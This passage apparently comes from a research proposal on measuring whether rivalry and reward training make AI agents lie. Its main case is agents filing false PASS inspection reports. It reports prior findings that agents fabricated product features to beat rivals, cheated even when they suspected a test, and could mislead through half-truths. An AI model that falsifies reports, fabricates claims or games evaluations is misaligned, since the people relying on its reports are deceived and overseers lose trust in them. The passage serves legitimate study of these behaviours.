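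One reason to expect rivalry to have almost no effect here is that the training algorithm uses only the reward, and a false PASS earns the same extra reward whether the agent faces a rival or a random draw. But the draw has to change as the rival's behaviour changes. A fixed draw would leave that extra reward unchanged but alter the average reward and its spread, which affects methods that divide by the standard deviation.

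Any remaining difference has to start with how the model responds to the description of the task. Training can then make the gap in lying rates much larger. In the earlier formula, training multiplies the odds of lying by e^(r/β). Suppose winning earns a reward of 1, so r is 0.5, and the penalty for drifting, β, is 0.2. The odds then rise about twelvefold. If mentioning a rival raises the initial rate of lying from 1% to 2%, the rates after training are about 11% alone and 20% in the contest. The gap grows from one percentage point to about nine, although the rival added nothing to the reward.

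The researchers should therefore compare odds. In this example, the odds of lying stay about twice as high in the contest throughout training. If the ratio grew, the model might be learning something specific to contests. To check this, they could give every trained copy the same new tasks, some with an opponent and some without. If contest training taught the model to pursue winning, the contest-trained copies should lie more in the new contests. Each condition would also need several training runs, because thousands of answers from one run can't show whether another run would turn out the same.

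The same approach could work for training on an audience's choices, where El and Zou's experiment lacked a condition with separate ratings. Researchers would have to measure how much extra reward a lie brings under each scheme. They could do this by inserting the same false claim into randomly chosen pitches, then adjust the size of the rewards until the claim adds the same amount under both schemes.

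### Confounds to control

All three conditions should give the agent the same goal, such as earning credits, so that the word "win" does not appear in only one of them. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace experiment, merchants without honesty instructions fabricated 65 to 88% of the features they added when prompted to match their rivals, and generally more when prompted to win at all costs. A separate experiment could vary the wording of the goal.

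A model may also fail to take the payoffs into account. Yang and colleagues found that a penalty that reduced dishonest merchants' sales barely changed their behaviour by itself. Fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points when the merchants also received a short note after each loss prompting them to reconsider their behaviour. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. Finding no difference between the three conditions would therefore mean little unless the agents could correctly state what each report would earn and also changed their behaviour when the prize was larger.

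Models may recognise the test. A die-rolling game would be a poor choice because a model may have read about the human experiments and could reproduce their results. Suspicion doesn't necessarily prevent misconduct, since *CheatBench* (2026) reports that agents still cheat when they suspect that someone is testing their honesty. It would be a bigger problem if suspicion differed between conditions, which could happen because a contest may look more like a game in which bluffing is acceptable. The researchers could have someone who doesn't know which condition each agent was in read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, and then check whether the differences in lying persist among agents that show no such signs.

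The agents should also act instead of describing what they would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answer to a short hypothetical question poorly predicts how it behaves as an agent, when it can use tools and has to pick the relevant facts out of a lot of other information. In the inspection task, the agent could find the record among ordinary files and submit its report through a form.

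Finally, agents that can report only PASS or FAIL can't tell half-truths. A version with a free-text field would show whether agents in one condition lie less but mislead more, for example by writing that the product "performed well in most checks" when it failed the one that mattered. Auditors would need the full record to catch this, and they shouldn't know which condition a report came from.
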